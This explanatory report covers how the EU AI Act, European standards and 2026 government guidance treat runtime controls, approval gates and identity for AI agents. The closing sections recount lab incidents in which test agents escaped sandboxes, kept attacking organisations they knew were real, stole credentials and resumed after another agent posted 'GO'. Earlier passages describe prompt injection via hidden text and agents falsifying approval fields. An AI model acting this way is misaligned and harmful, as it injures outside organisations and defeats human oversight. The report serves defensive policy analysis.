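Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and adopt measures against them. The European Commission's *Article 9*, from its online edition of the amended Act, lists three steps for choosing these measures. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it must add controls for risks "that cannot be eliminated". It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Because the second step covers only risks that the first cannot eliminate, the steps are in order of preference, and a provider cannot rely on a warning in the manual when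 a redesign is feasible.

Suppose the screening agent might reject qualified people. The provider could remove its access to email, hold each rejection until a recruiter approves it, or advise recruiters to check its work. Article 9 ranks these options in that order of preference but does not fix how far the provider must go. Design may reduce a risk without eliminating it, as long as the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who decides this, but in practice the provider does so first.

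The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set in advance. Such thresholds suit a model's judgment, which will sometimes be wrong. If the provider allows the agent to reject 2 per cent of qualified applicants and 5,000 apply, the agent can reject 100 of them and stay within the threshold. Thresholds are a poor fit for a rule that no rejection goes out without a recruiter's approval, because a single exception breaks the rule. A provider could formally verify the software that applies such a rule, but Article 9 does not require this.

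Article 11 requires a technical file that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities enough information to assess it. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the system's design, test reports, human oversight measures and risk management. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger companies. Article 17 also requires a quality management system set out in "written policies, procedures and instructions" (RGPD, *Article 17*). The system must include techniques for "design verification", which would allow formal verification but also a review meeting with minutes.

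High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, so they need logging software, and a promise to keep records by hand is not enough. According to RGPD's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures in how people delegate to a system and oversee it. For example, a log might show that a recruiter approved a rejection at 14:02, but not whether she had opened the application.

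### Human oversight and the stop button

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what those people must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output, and to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

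The stop button is one of the few mechanisms the Act names. Like other kill switches, it doesn't reverse what the system has already done. If a recruiter notices an error when the agent has processed 150 of 400 applications, those 150 applicants already have their answers. Stopping the agent protects the other 250, provided that the safe state leaves their applications pending.

The power to "override or reverse" leaves a similar gap. A recruiter who approves each rejection before it goes out can override the agent, while one who reopens an application the next morning can only reverse its decision. The "or" arguably lets a provider offer only reversal. A strict authority could reply that Article 14 also requires oversight to aim to "prevent or minimise" risks, and that a rejected candidate may have taken another job by morning. The article also lets the provider build oversight measures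 into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, so an approval step could exist only as a procedure in the employer's handbook.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring a gate in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. But the rule applies to the deployer and does not require software to block the action until both people have confirmed the identification. Under *Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two checks automatically.

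The same recital says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This is close to Anderson's condition that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. However, a recital helps courts interpret the articles but does not create a duty, and Article 14 does not repeat the phrase.

Even a genuine approval step depends on the reviewer's judgment and time. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea, although reviewers do not always judge AI decisions well. A recruiter would need six hours and 40 minutes to review 400 proposed rejections at one minute each.

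### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The provider may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this, but does not have to. Article 15 does not expressly require the agent to hold the email if the software that checks for a recruiter's approval crashes.

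The system must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. That plausibly covers an applicant who hides an instruction in white text to rank her first. A filter could provide this resistance, or a design that keeps application text away from the part of the agent that can send emails. The article lists several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate".

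*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define those three terms. The Act relies on technical standards to supply the detail engineers need.

### What the European standards add

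If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" means the provider does not have to justify its own method from scratch. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the European Commission's request. After they publish a standard, the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption comes from this reference.

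To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that a draft could skip its final vote if the earlier consultation, called the enquiry, went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version of the standard. A valid objection that a draft lacked runtime controls might therefore not be addressed until the second edition.

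The standards that bear most directly on these articles are at different stages:

- EN 18286 covers quality management under Article 17. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and says it takes effect on 14 October. It calls the standard harmonised, but a catalogue entry from June, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), marked it "Not Harmonized" under the Act, and adoption alone does not change that.
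- prEN 18228 covers risk management under Article 9. The draft went to enquiry in May 2026, and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still listed it as under development in September.
- prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, which are the subjects of Articles 12 to 14. It was also under development in September.
- Two other drafts address Article 15: prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282 for cybersecurity. Neither is among the published standards on the Luxembourg list.

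Nothing public suggests that these standards will require runtime blocking or formal methods. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18228, has a clause on the hierarchy of risk control, but none of its headings mentions either. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable levels. Its definition of verification allows evidence from inspection, testing, alternative calculations or document review. A proof would presumably qualify, and a careful reading of the design might too. The draft's examples of things to test include a requirements document and a user guide.

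The draft also defines the "state of the art", which the provider takes into account when deciding whether a system is fit to sell. The definition does not necessarily include experimental research, so a provider could argue that it need not consider formally verified monitors for agents until they are established practice. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the draft of EN 18286, which covers quality management, as turning Article 17 into controls for governance, documentation, the system's lifecycle and evidence. A duty to hold actions for approval would fit better in prEN 18229-1, which deals with oversight.

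### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose the screening agent reads applications, scores them against a job description, invites the highest scorers to interview and emails rejections to the rest. Annex III lists AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. A provider can claim an exception for a system that poses no significant risk if it documents its reasons and registers the system. The exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their work history almost certainly counts as profiling.

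The provider must write a risk assessment that covers wrongful rejection and discrimination, a test plan with thresholds, the technical file, quality procedures, and instructions that state the agent's accuracy and explain how recruiters should supervise it. The provider must also update the risk assessment as it learns how the agent behaves in use.

The provider must also give the agent automatic logs, an interface that lets recruiters understand and override a score, a way to stop it, and some defence against manipulated applications. Recruiters cannot override a score or stop the agent unless the software lets them, so documents alone would not satisfy Articles 12, 14 and 15.

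But the provider could meet the wording of many other duties with paperwork, since Articles 11 and 17 and much of Article 9 mainly require documents. More importantly, the provider could leave the approval of rejections to the employer. The agent would send each rejection immediately, and the instructions would tell recruiters to review the day's decisions every evening and reverse any mistakes with a "reopen" button. If it also had a log and a stop button, this agent would arguably have everything that Articles 12 and 14 specifically name, yet nothing would prevent a wrongful rejection from reaching an applicant.

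A block would be easy to add because the request to send a rejection identifies the applicant. A policy engine could refuse the request unless a recruiter had already recorded a decision on that application. As with supplier ranking, the engine could not check whether the scores are fair, for instance to older applicants, so the provider would still need tests and human judgment.

### Whether the duties compel technical controls

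One view is that the Act already requires the provider to add the block. Article 9 requires it to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and holding an email for approval is plainly feasible. A provider that relied on evening reviews would have to explain why it had rejected a cheap and more effective measure. Because the Act specifies results rather than mechanisms, it can also cover agents that did not exist when lawmakers drafted it. Engineers can already connect its general duties to particular designs. The AAI Institute, for example, matches Article 15 to practices such as running software in isolated containers.

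The opposing view starts from the limited role of outside assessors. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require one, according to the preamble of the 2026 regulation. So the provider of a hiring agent assesses its own compliance. It sets the thresholds, judges the remaining risk, decides what is "appropriate" and writes the file that demonstrates its compliance. The regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies that outside assessors are qualified to examine.

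Documents can then take the place of the controls they describe. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* offers yes-or-no checks for showing compliance, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. These checks are useful, but a provider can answer yes to both even if the system performed poorly in the tests.

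The 2026 regulation took a more direct approach to non-consensual sexual images. From 2 December 2026, it bans the sale of AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" this. The preamble's examples of safeguards include runtime prompt guardrails and content filters. Providers don't have to use these particular safeguards, but they may not sell the system without effective ones. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for high-risk agents, such as a ban on selling hiring agents that send rejections unless the agents have safeguards to reliably prevent them from sending rejections without approval.

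The first view is the better reading of Article 9, at least where a harm is hard to reverse and blocking the action causes little disruption. The second better describes what is likely to happen before a product goes on sale, because nobody outside the company has to agree with its reading. An authority can still intervene later, but by then the agent may already have rejected thousands of people. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority and, if it is insufficient, ask that authority to organise technical tests of the system.

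## Government guidance on AI agents in 2026

In 2026 several governments published guidance specifically on AI agents. Almost all of it is voluntary, but it often names the mechanism that should stop an agent's action. The EU AI Act leaves that choice to the provider, and none of its duties for high-risk systems deals specifically with agents.

### Five categories of risk

In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It is for organisations that design, build, sell or run agents, particularly in government and critical infrastructure. The agencies advise them to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. They group the risks of agents into five categories.

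Privilege risks come from what an agent has permission to do. The agencies' example is a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the company reviewed only once, before launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, since someone without authority gets a trusted program to use its authority for them.

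Design and configuration risks arise from how engineers put the system together. For example, a customer-support agent relies on permission decisions stored at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can call sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check. The attacker can also reach the billing and refund agents, because nobody separated them from the customer-support agent.

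Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected or harmful ways, on their own or because someone manipulates them. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. If its file permissions allow it, a patching agent might delete the firewall logs when a malicious insider asks it to "clean up" while installing an update.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. A small coordination fault can make agents pass an unclear task back and forth until the system runs out of resources, and one agent's invented answer can become the next agent's input. Accountability risks arise when it is hard to trace what went wrong. If three agents each handle part of a payment approval and keep separate logs, investigators may not be able to tell which one made the mistake.

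Runtime blocks help most with the first two categories. They also limit the damage from bad behaviour, because a rule against deleting logs works regardless of why the agent tries to delete them. They help less with structural risks, because each call in a chain can pass its check even when the chain as a whole goes wrong.

### Counting the recommendations

The agencies' advice on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents contains 108 recommendations. The table sorts them by the four kinds of requirement. It leaves out 14 recommendations about future research and cooperation, and 18 general security prerequisites listed in an appendix.

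| Kind of requirement | Design | Development | Deployment | Operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 8 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 37 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 22 |
| Testing | 0 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Documentary | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| None of the four | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 19 |
| All | 14 | 34 | 23 | 37 | 108 |

Each recommendation counts once, under the kind of measure its wording mainly calls for. A recommendation that lists several measures counts as blocking if it requires a block, but not if the organisation could choose a weaker measure instead. For example, the advice to have anomaly detection "trigger alerts or pauses" counts as monitoring, because an alert alone would satisfy it.

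Six identity checks, such as fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, count as blocks because a caller that fails the check cannot proceed. Filters on what the agent reads do not count because they change the model's input but cannot block an action. Explicit "do-not-do" rules are in the last row because they may be only instructions to the model. That row also includes training methods, rollback and general advice such as using several layers of security. Moving the identity checks out would leave 31 blocks, and adding the four recommendations on filtering would bring the total to 41, but blocking would be the largest group in either case.

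The blocking recommendations form a fairly complete design for the purchasing agent. The agent could use only tools on an approved list. A central policy decision point would check every request and return "allow" or "deny". The credential for placing an order would last only as long as the order took, and a person would have to approve any high-impact purchase before the agent placed it. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, would decide which purchases count as high-impact.

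Several recommendations also come close to Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. Checking each request at a central point is a form of constant invocation. Under the recommendations, agents should also not be able to change their own privileges, write to their own logs or override their safety constraints, which covers much of what he meant by tamper-proof. None of the recommendations covers his third condition, that the checker be small enough to analyse completely, and none includes formal verification.

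The agencies accept controls that rely on a model's judgment instead of fixed rules. They suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. Both controls can block an action, but if the agents share an underlying model, a forged invoice that deceives one may deceive the others.

The guidance does not rank its recommendations or set a required minimum. A company could adopt 60 of them, leave out every approval gate, and still say it follows the guidance. The agencies call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight essential. Of these, only human oversight necessarily includes something that could stop an action, and it can do so only if the action waits for the person.

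### NIST's move from questions to design tenets

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January, with comments due by 9 March. CAISI became CAISSI after an executive order in September required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

The notice covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and it focuses on risks that come from the model. These are hostile data that misleads the model, backdoors planted in it, and sound models that pursue the wrong objective. NIST asked which controls work and how mature they are, including controls in the model, in the system around it, and in human oversight. It also asked how far organisations can undo an agent's unwanted actions. NIST did not propose any controls in the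 notice.

A second NIST project concerns identity, meaning how a system identifies which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. On 5 February, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds demonstrations from commercially available technology, published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* proposed showing how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew around 650 responses by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, and more respondents wanted existing standards to evolve than wanted new ones.

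In August the centre described what it had learned from the comments and from talking to companies. NIST's *Back to the Future* criticises five common practices:

- People give agents their own passwords, so nobody can tell afterwards who acted.
- Agents carry keys that stay valid for a long time and work for anyone who obtains them.
- Agents have much broader access than their tasks need.
- Agents run on a person's computer under that person's account.
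- Companies rely too heavily on asking people for approval.

The second practice shows why identity matters for blocking. If the purchasing agent keeps a permanent key to the ordering system in a configuration file, anyone who copies the key can place orders without going through the agent or its checks. A token that expires within minutes and works for only one order is much less useful to a thief. NIST notes that standards for such tokens already exist, but warns that an agent with strictly limited access may still find stray credentials or exploit a vulnerability to gain more access.

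NIST compares repeated approval requests from agents to an attack in which someone sends login prompts to a person's phone until the person taps "yes" to make them stop. Users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading. One remedy NIST mentions is a "flight plan", a set of planned actions that the user approves together. This would reduce the number of prompts, but it would prevent unapproved actions only if software refused any action outside the plan.

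*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* followed on 27 October. Booth (2026) wrote its ten tenets with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. The system should separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and record the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter.

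NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and recommends combining four measures to stop a confused deputy: delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. In the procurement example, a record of delegation would show that the agent was acting for a buyer who has no authority over payments. Under least privilege, the agent would have no standing access to the payment system. Because the policy sits outside the agent, a forged invoice could not lead the agent to change it. A deterministic access decision would block the payment however persuasive the invoice was.

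Requiring deterministic access decisions goes further than the six agencies did, since a second AI model's opinion would not qualify. But an agent authorized to order from an approved vendor can still order 10,000 pumps instead of ten, and an access rule will stop it only if someone has also set a quantity limit.

NIST accepts that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example designs and lessons from its laboratory. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that one demonstration, which the centre outlined in September, will identify and authorise agents that help develop software. A separate NIST outline covers testing and verification.

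### The missing overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, including general controls on access and least privilege. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by choosing the relevant controls and explaining how to apply them. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, with separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents.

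The agent overlays were not available when comments on the January notice closed in March 2026, and many respondents asked for them. NIST's August post on identity recommends several existing protocols but does not mention an overlay. Without one, a company can apply the general controls to its purchasing agent but has to work out the details itself. For example, SP 800-53 calls for a system to enforce approved access. An agent overlay could specify that this means checking every tool call, including calls a second agent makes on behalf of the first.

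### What companies and researchers asked NIST for

More than 80 organisations sent substantive comments on the January notice. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest from the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) found that the most common request was to extend existing frameworks rather than create new ones. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were among those asking for agent-specific additions to the AI Risk Management Framework, SP 800-53 and related documents. Security staff and auditors already know these texts, so additions would be quicker to adopt than a new framework.

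Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, also argued for at least one deterministic layer of runtime enforcement outside the model. Other respondents cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90 per cent of the time. CrowdStrike and Elastic sell security software, so they would benefit from such a requirement. The Forum's support is harder to attribute to self-interest, because the argument implies that its own members' models have inadequate defences.

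The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, wrote that people and agents expect fine-grained decisions from identity systems, but that the systems organisations have deployed are often less mature. If a standard required a policy decision on every request, many companies would therefore have to replace or extend their existing systems.

Trade associations, including the Consumer Technology Association, TechNet and BSA, wanted guidance to be voluntary, risk-based and non-prescriptive. A blocking requirement could fit this position if NIST recommended that no order reach an unapproved vendor and let companies choose how to ensure that. It would conflict with this position if NIST also specified that the check must follow fixed rules, because a company that relies on a second model to review orders would not meet the guidance. A non-prescriptive standard allows for better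 designs, but a company could also use it to claim that its model's own refusals are enough.

ACT, an association of app developers, was concerned about costs for small companies and warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut them out. Wallsten and Oh Lam take the concern seriously but do not think it is a major problem yet, because the respondents come from many parts of the industry and no single firm could impose its design. They worry more that NIST's standards process could favor one company's approach to agent identity, which every other firm would then have to build around.

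The burden on a small developer would depend a lot on how the requirement was written. A two-person company could set up an allow list of tools and a spending cap, but would probably need a supplier for a central decision point, a registry of agents and cryptographic proof of what code each agent is running. Scaling the duties to what an agent can do would reduce the burden, since an agent that only reads a catalogue needs few of these controls.

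Two other requests concern how to judge these controls. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, well above what agents now achieve. An agent that handles 1,000 orders a day would fail once a day at 99.9 per cent and once every 100 days at 99.999 per cent. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If the purchasing agent uses its own valid credentials to pay a fraudster, the company might not have to treat the payment as an incident, because nobody has broken in.

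### The case for deterministic controls first

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, made the most developed argument for putting deterministic controls first and using AI supervisors only as a supplement. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, argues that a fixed rule outside the model "cannot be deceived because it does not reason", whereas a model that checks another model may be vulnerable to the same tricks. An agent able to deceive human evaluators could in principle deceive an AI evaluator too. He cites work by the institute's president and his research group at MIT, which found that this kind of supervision fails predictably when the supervised model is more capable than its supervisor.

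The argument is convincing for rules like the one on approved vendors, because no text in an invoice can change the result of the check. But a check is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. If the agent fills in the field that records whether a manager has approved an order, it can enter a false value and the check will pass. The approval has to come from a system that the agent cannot write to. A person who approves an order after reading the agent's summary can be deceived in the same way, even if the gate itself is deterministic.

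Checks on single actions would also miss what Mallah calls the synthetic insider, an agent with legitimate access that gradually gathers data, credentials and influence through steps that are each permitted. A rule on running totals would catch some of this, but only for quantities someone thought to track. Spotting a suspicious pattern that nobody defined in advance takes judgment, and doing so at an agent's speed probably requires another model. AI supervisors are therefore useful for detecting such patterns, even though no company should rely on them to stop a payment.

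Mallah also asks for monitoring systems that can shut an agent down without asking for permission, because an agent may act faster than a person can respond to an alert. Like a kill switch, this blocks only later actions. Tools should fail closed, so that a crash in the check stops the action. Claude Code's hooks let an action through after most kinds of error, so they would need extra protection to fail closed.

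His other proposals include permissions that expire unless someone renews them, caps on how many further agents an agent can launch, and a waiting area for actions that affect outsiders. He particularly emphasises actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message or settling a payment. He would have a person authorise these beforehand, because reversing them is technically harder than preventing them.

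Like most respondents, Mallah would build on NIST's existing frameworks, but he identifies three gaps. The frameworks assume that a system has a fixed set of weak points and behaves predictably. They do not specify whose instructions take priority when the user, the developer and another agent disagree. They also do not address harm that arises from interactions among many agents, each of which would pass inspection on its own.

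He also distinguishes what organisations could do now from what still needs research. Limiting permissions and keeping audit logs are well understood but rarely done properly for agents, while there is no validated method for detecting unplanned coordination between agents. A standard could therefore reasonably require permission limits and audit logs, but if it required organisations to detect coordination, they would mostly just produce documents.

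Beyond technical controls, the filing calls for outside assessment instead of self-assessment, mandatory incident reporting, and clear legal liability for developers and users. Trade associations that want voluntary guidance would presumably oppose much of this. The filing's technical argument does not depend on these proposals, and a company could put deterministic controls first without any change in the law.

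### Singapore's framework and the Berkeley profile

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. In four parts, the framework recommends that organisations assess and limit risks before deploying an agent, keep people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls and processes in place, and help users use the agent responsibly. The first part includes limits on the agent's tools and data, and the second includes points at which a person must approve an action, so the framework allows for controls that block an agent's actions. Much of the rest recommends assigned roles, tests, monitoring and training.

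UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a risk-management profile for agents the following month. A profile, much like an overlay, adapts a general framework to a particular use. This one follows the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (govern, map, measure and manage), so it is a worked example of what most respondents asked NIST to do.

Singapore's framework starts with the decision to use an agent, the Berkeley profile with the risk-management cycle, and the six agencies' guidance with the security of each component. Under Singapore's framework, the company with the purchasing agent would decide before launch what the agent could buy and which purchases needed approval. Under the Berkeley profile, it would assess how the agent could cause harm, measure that risk and keep managing it. The six agencies' guidance is the most useful of the three to the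 engineer building the approval gate, because it covers the credentials, the decision point and the logs.

### Permissions for agents whose tasks change

One criticism of the Berkeley profile, from Stanford, is that permissions fixed in advance do not suit agents whose scope changes as they work. For example, if a buyer asks the purchasing agent to replace a broken pump, the agent needs the maintenance records to find the right model, which nobody expected it to read. With narrow permissions it cannot finish the job, but giving it every permission it might ever need would largely defeat the purpose of least privilege.

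The objection applies well beyond the Berkeley profile, since most of the blocking recommendations in the six-agency guidance involve permissions. NIST recognised the problem early and asked in its February concept paper whether authorisation should adapt in real time, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

Part of the answer is to separate the permission from the rule that grants it. The company can set a rule in advance that an agent working on an open repair order may read that machine's maintenance records until the order closes. If a pump breaks on Tuesday and its repair order closes on Wednesday, the agent gains access and then loses it without any change to the rule. The decision is still deterministic, because the same agent with the same repair order always gets the same answer.

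The six agencies also warn that static checks often miss the context of an agent's decisions, and that an attacker can exploit a "stale 'allow' decision" if the system checks permissions only at start-up. They recommend checking permissions at every request and issuing credentials just in time. NIST's August post mentions newer standards that let an agent request a narrowly defined permission for one transaction, and others meant to reduce the authority passed on when one agent delegates to another.

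This reply works when somebody can foresee the type of change, even if not the particular case. When no rule covers a need, the system must refuse the request or ask a person. The more often the agent's work raises such needs, the more often the system asks, which leads back to the approval fatigue that NIST describes. Letting the agent widen its own scope would avoid these requests but give up the control, and the six agencies advise against it.

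Permissions that change from task to task can also combine to give an agent access that no one intended. The agent might gain access to maintenance records for one task, supplier contracts for another and staff calendars for a third. Each grant could be justified, but an attacker might combine the information to learn when a plant will be short of parts and staff. Letting grants expire helps because they no longer overlap, provided that the agent does not keep what it has read.

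The criticism therefore holds for permissions that a company sets once and never revisits. It is much weaker against rules that the company writes in advance and software applies to each request. For agents with open-ended tasks, such as general web research, a company may not be able to write such rules in a way that is both useful and safe. The agencies' advice to keep agents to clearly defined, low-risk tasks makes most sense in those cases.

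### Which of these documents bind anyone

None of the new guidance creates a legal duty. The six agencies say what organisations "should" do, and their disclaimer describes the material as general in nature. In its January notice, NIST only asks for information. The design tenets are a starting point for demonstrations, and the project they belong to does not yet have a formal description, which NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists among the next planning steps. Singapore's framework is voluntary, and a university has no power to make its risk profile binding.

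US federal agencies must apply controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to their own information systems, and contractors often have to meet them to do business with the government. An SP 800-53 overlay for AI agents could therefore have practical force that a blog post lacks, which is one reason its contents matter to companies that would like NIST's guidance to stay general.

Voluntary guidance can also become binding in other ways. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and expect government buyers and insurers to write it into their conditions. If the purchasing agent paid a forged invoice, a customer who lost money could argue that the company should have required approval first, as six national agencies had recommended. The company would have to respond to that argument, though the court could reject it.

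In a contract, the wording of the guidance matters as much as its status. Requiring a supplier to follow the six-agency guidance would commit it to very little, because it could choose among 108 recommendations. The buyer could test compliance if the contract instead copied out a specific recommendation, such as the rule that an agent must not carry out high-impact actions without a person's prior approval, and defined "high-impact".

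## Agents that left their test environments at AI laboratories in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. Both companies were running cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attempts hacking exercises so that its developer can judge how dangerous it might be. Developers usually run these tests without the finished product's safeguards to learn what the model itself can do, so the safety of everyone else depends on containing the test. OpenAI had put a technical barrier around its agents, whereas Anthropic had only told its models that they were offline.

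### Anthropic's offline test that was online

Anthropic meant its exercises to stay inside a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The test machines were part of an environment run by an outside firm, Irregular. Because the two companies had misunderstood each other, the machines had a live internet connection, and there was no technical block.

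A prompt cannot block an action, and this one did not forbid any or limit where the models could search. It also described the environment falsely, and the models mostly treated the real companies they reached as part of the exercise. The false description may have been worse than saying nothing, since Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had disclosed the connection.

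Six runs led to unauthorised access at three organisations. In the most serious case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published software that ended up on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded again that everything was simulated. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic says this may be a sign that newer models behave better, but warns that three isolated incidents are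 not a controlled comparison.

The breaches began in April, but nobody noticed them at the time. After OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 past runs. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found the three incidents by 24 July. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

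Anthropic promised more continuous monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on its vendors. It also concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. This change is the most likely to block an agent. The company says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but it does not report having tested this.

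### OpenAI's sandbox

In the affected tests, OpenAI intended agents to have no internet access and agents working on separate tasks not to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the agents in sandboxes it had tested, so there was a technical barrier. The agents got past it by exploiting flaws in a shared service that they could reach from inside the sandbox. By Anderson's reasoning, such a service has to meet the same conditions as the barrier itself.

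The agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of them were running an unreleased research model. The agents were looking for help with their test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents already had the answer the test asked for, but they had read online that the scoring also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

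Some agents refused to take part. One paused because it judged the next step unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO". An approval gate that accepted approvals from other agents would not have helped.

OpenAI had several chances to find the problem earlier:

- In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet.
- On 4 July heavy agent activity brought down the shared service. The security team repaired and rebuilt it, but the leaders of that response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen.
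- On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, agents regained access to the internet.
- On 11 July they began to break into Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July.
- On 19 July an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate, and it made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the breach when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

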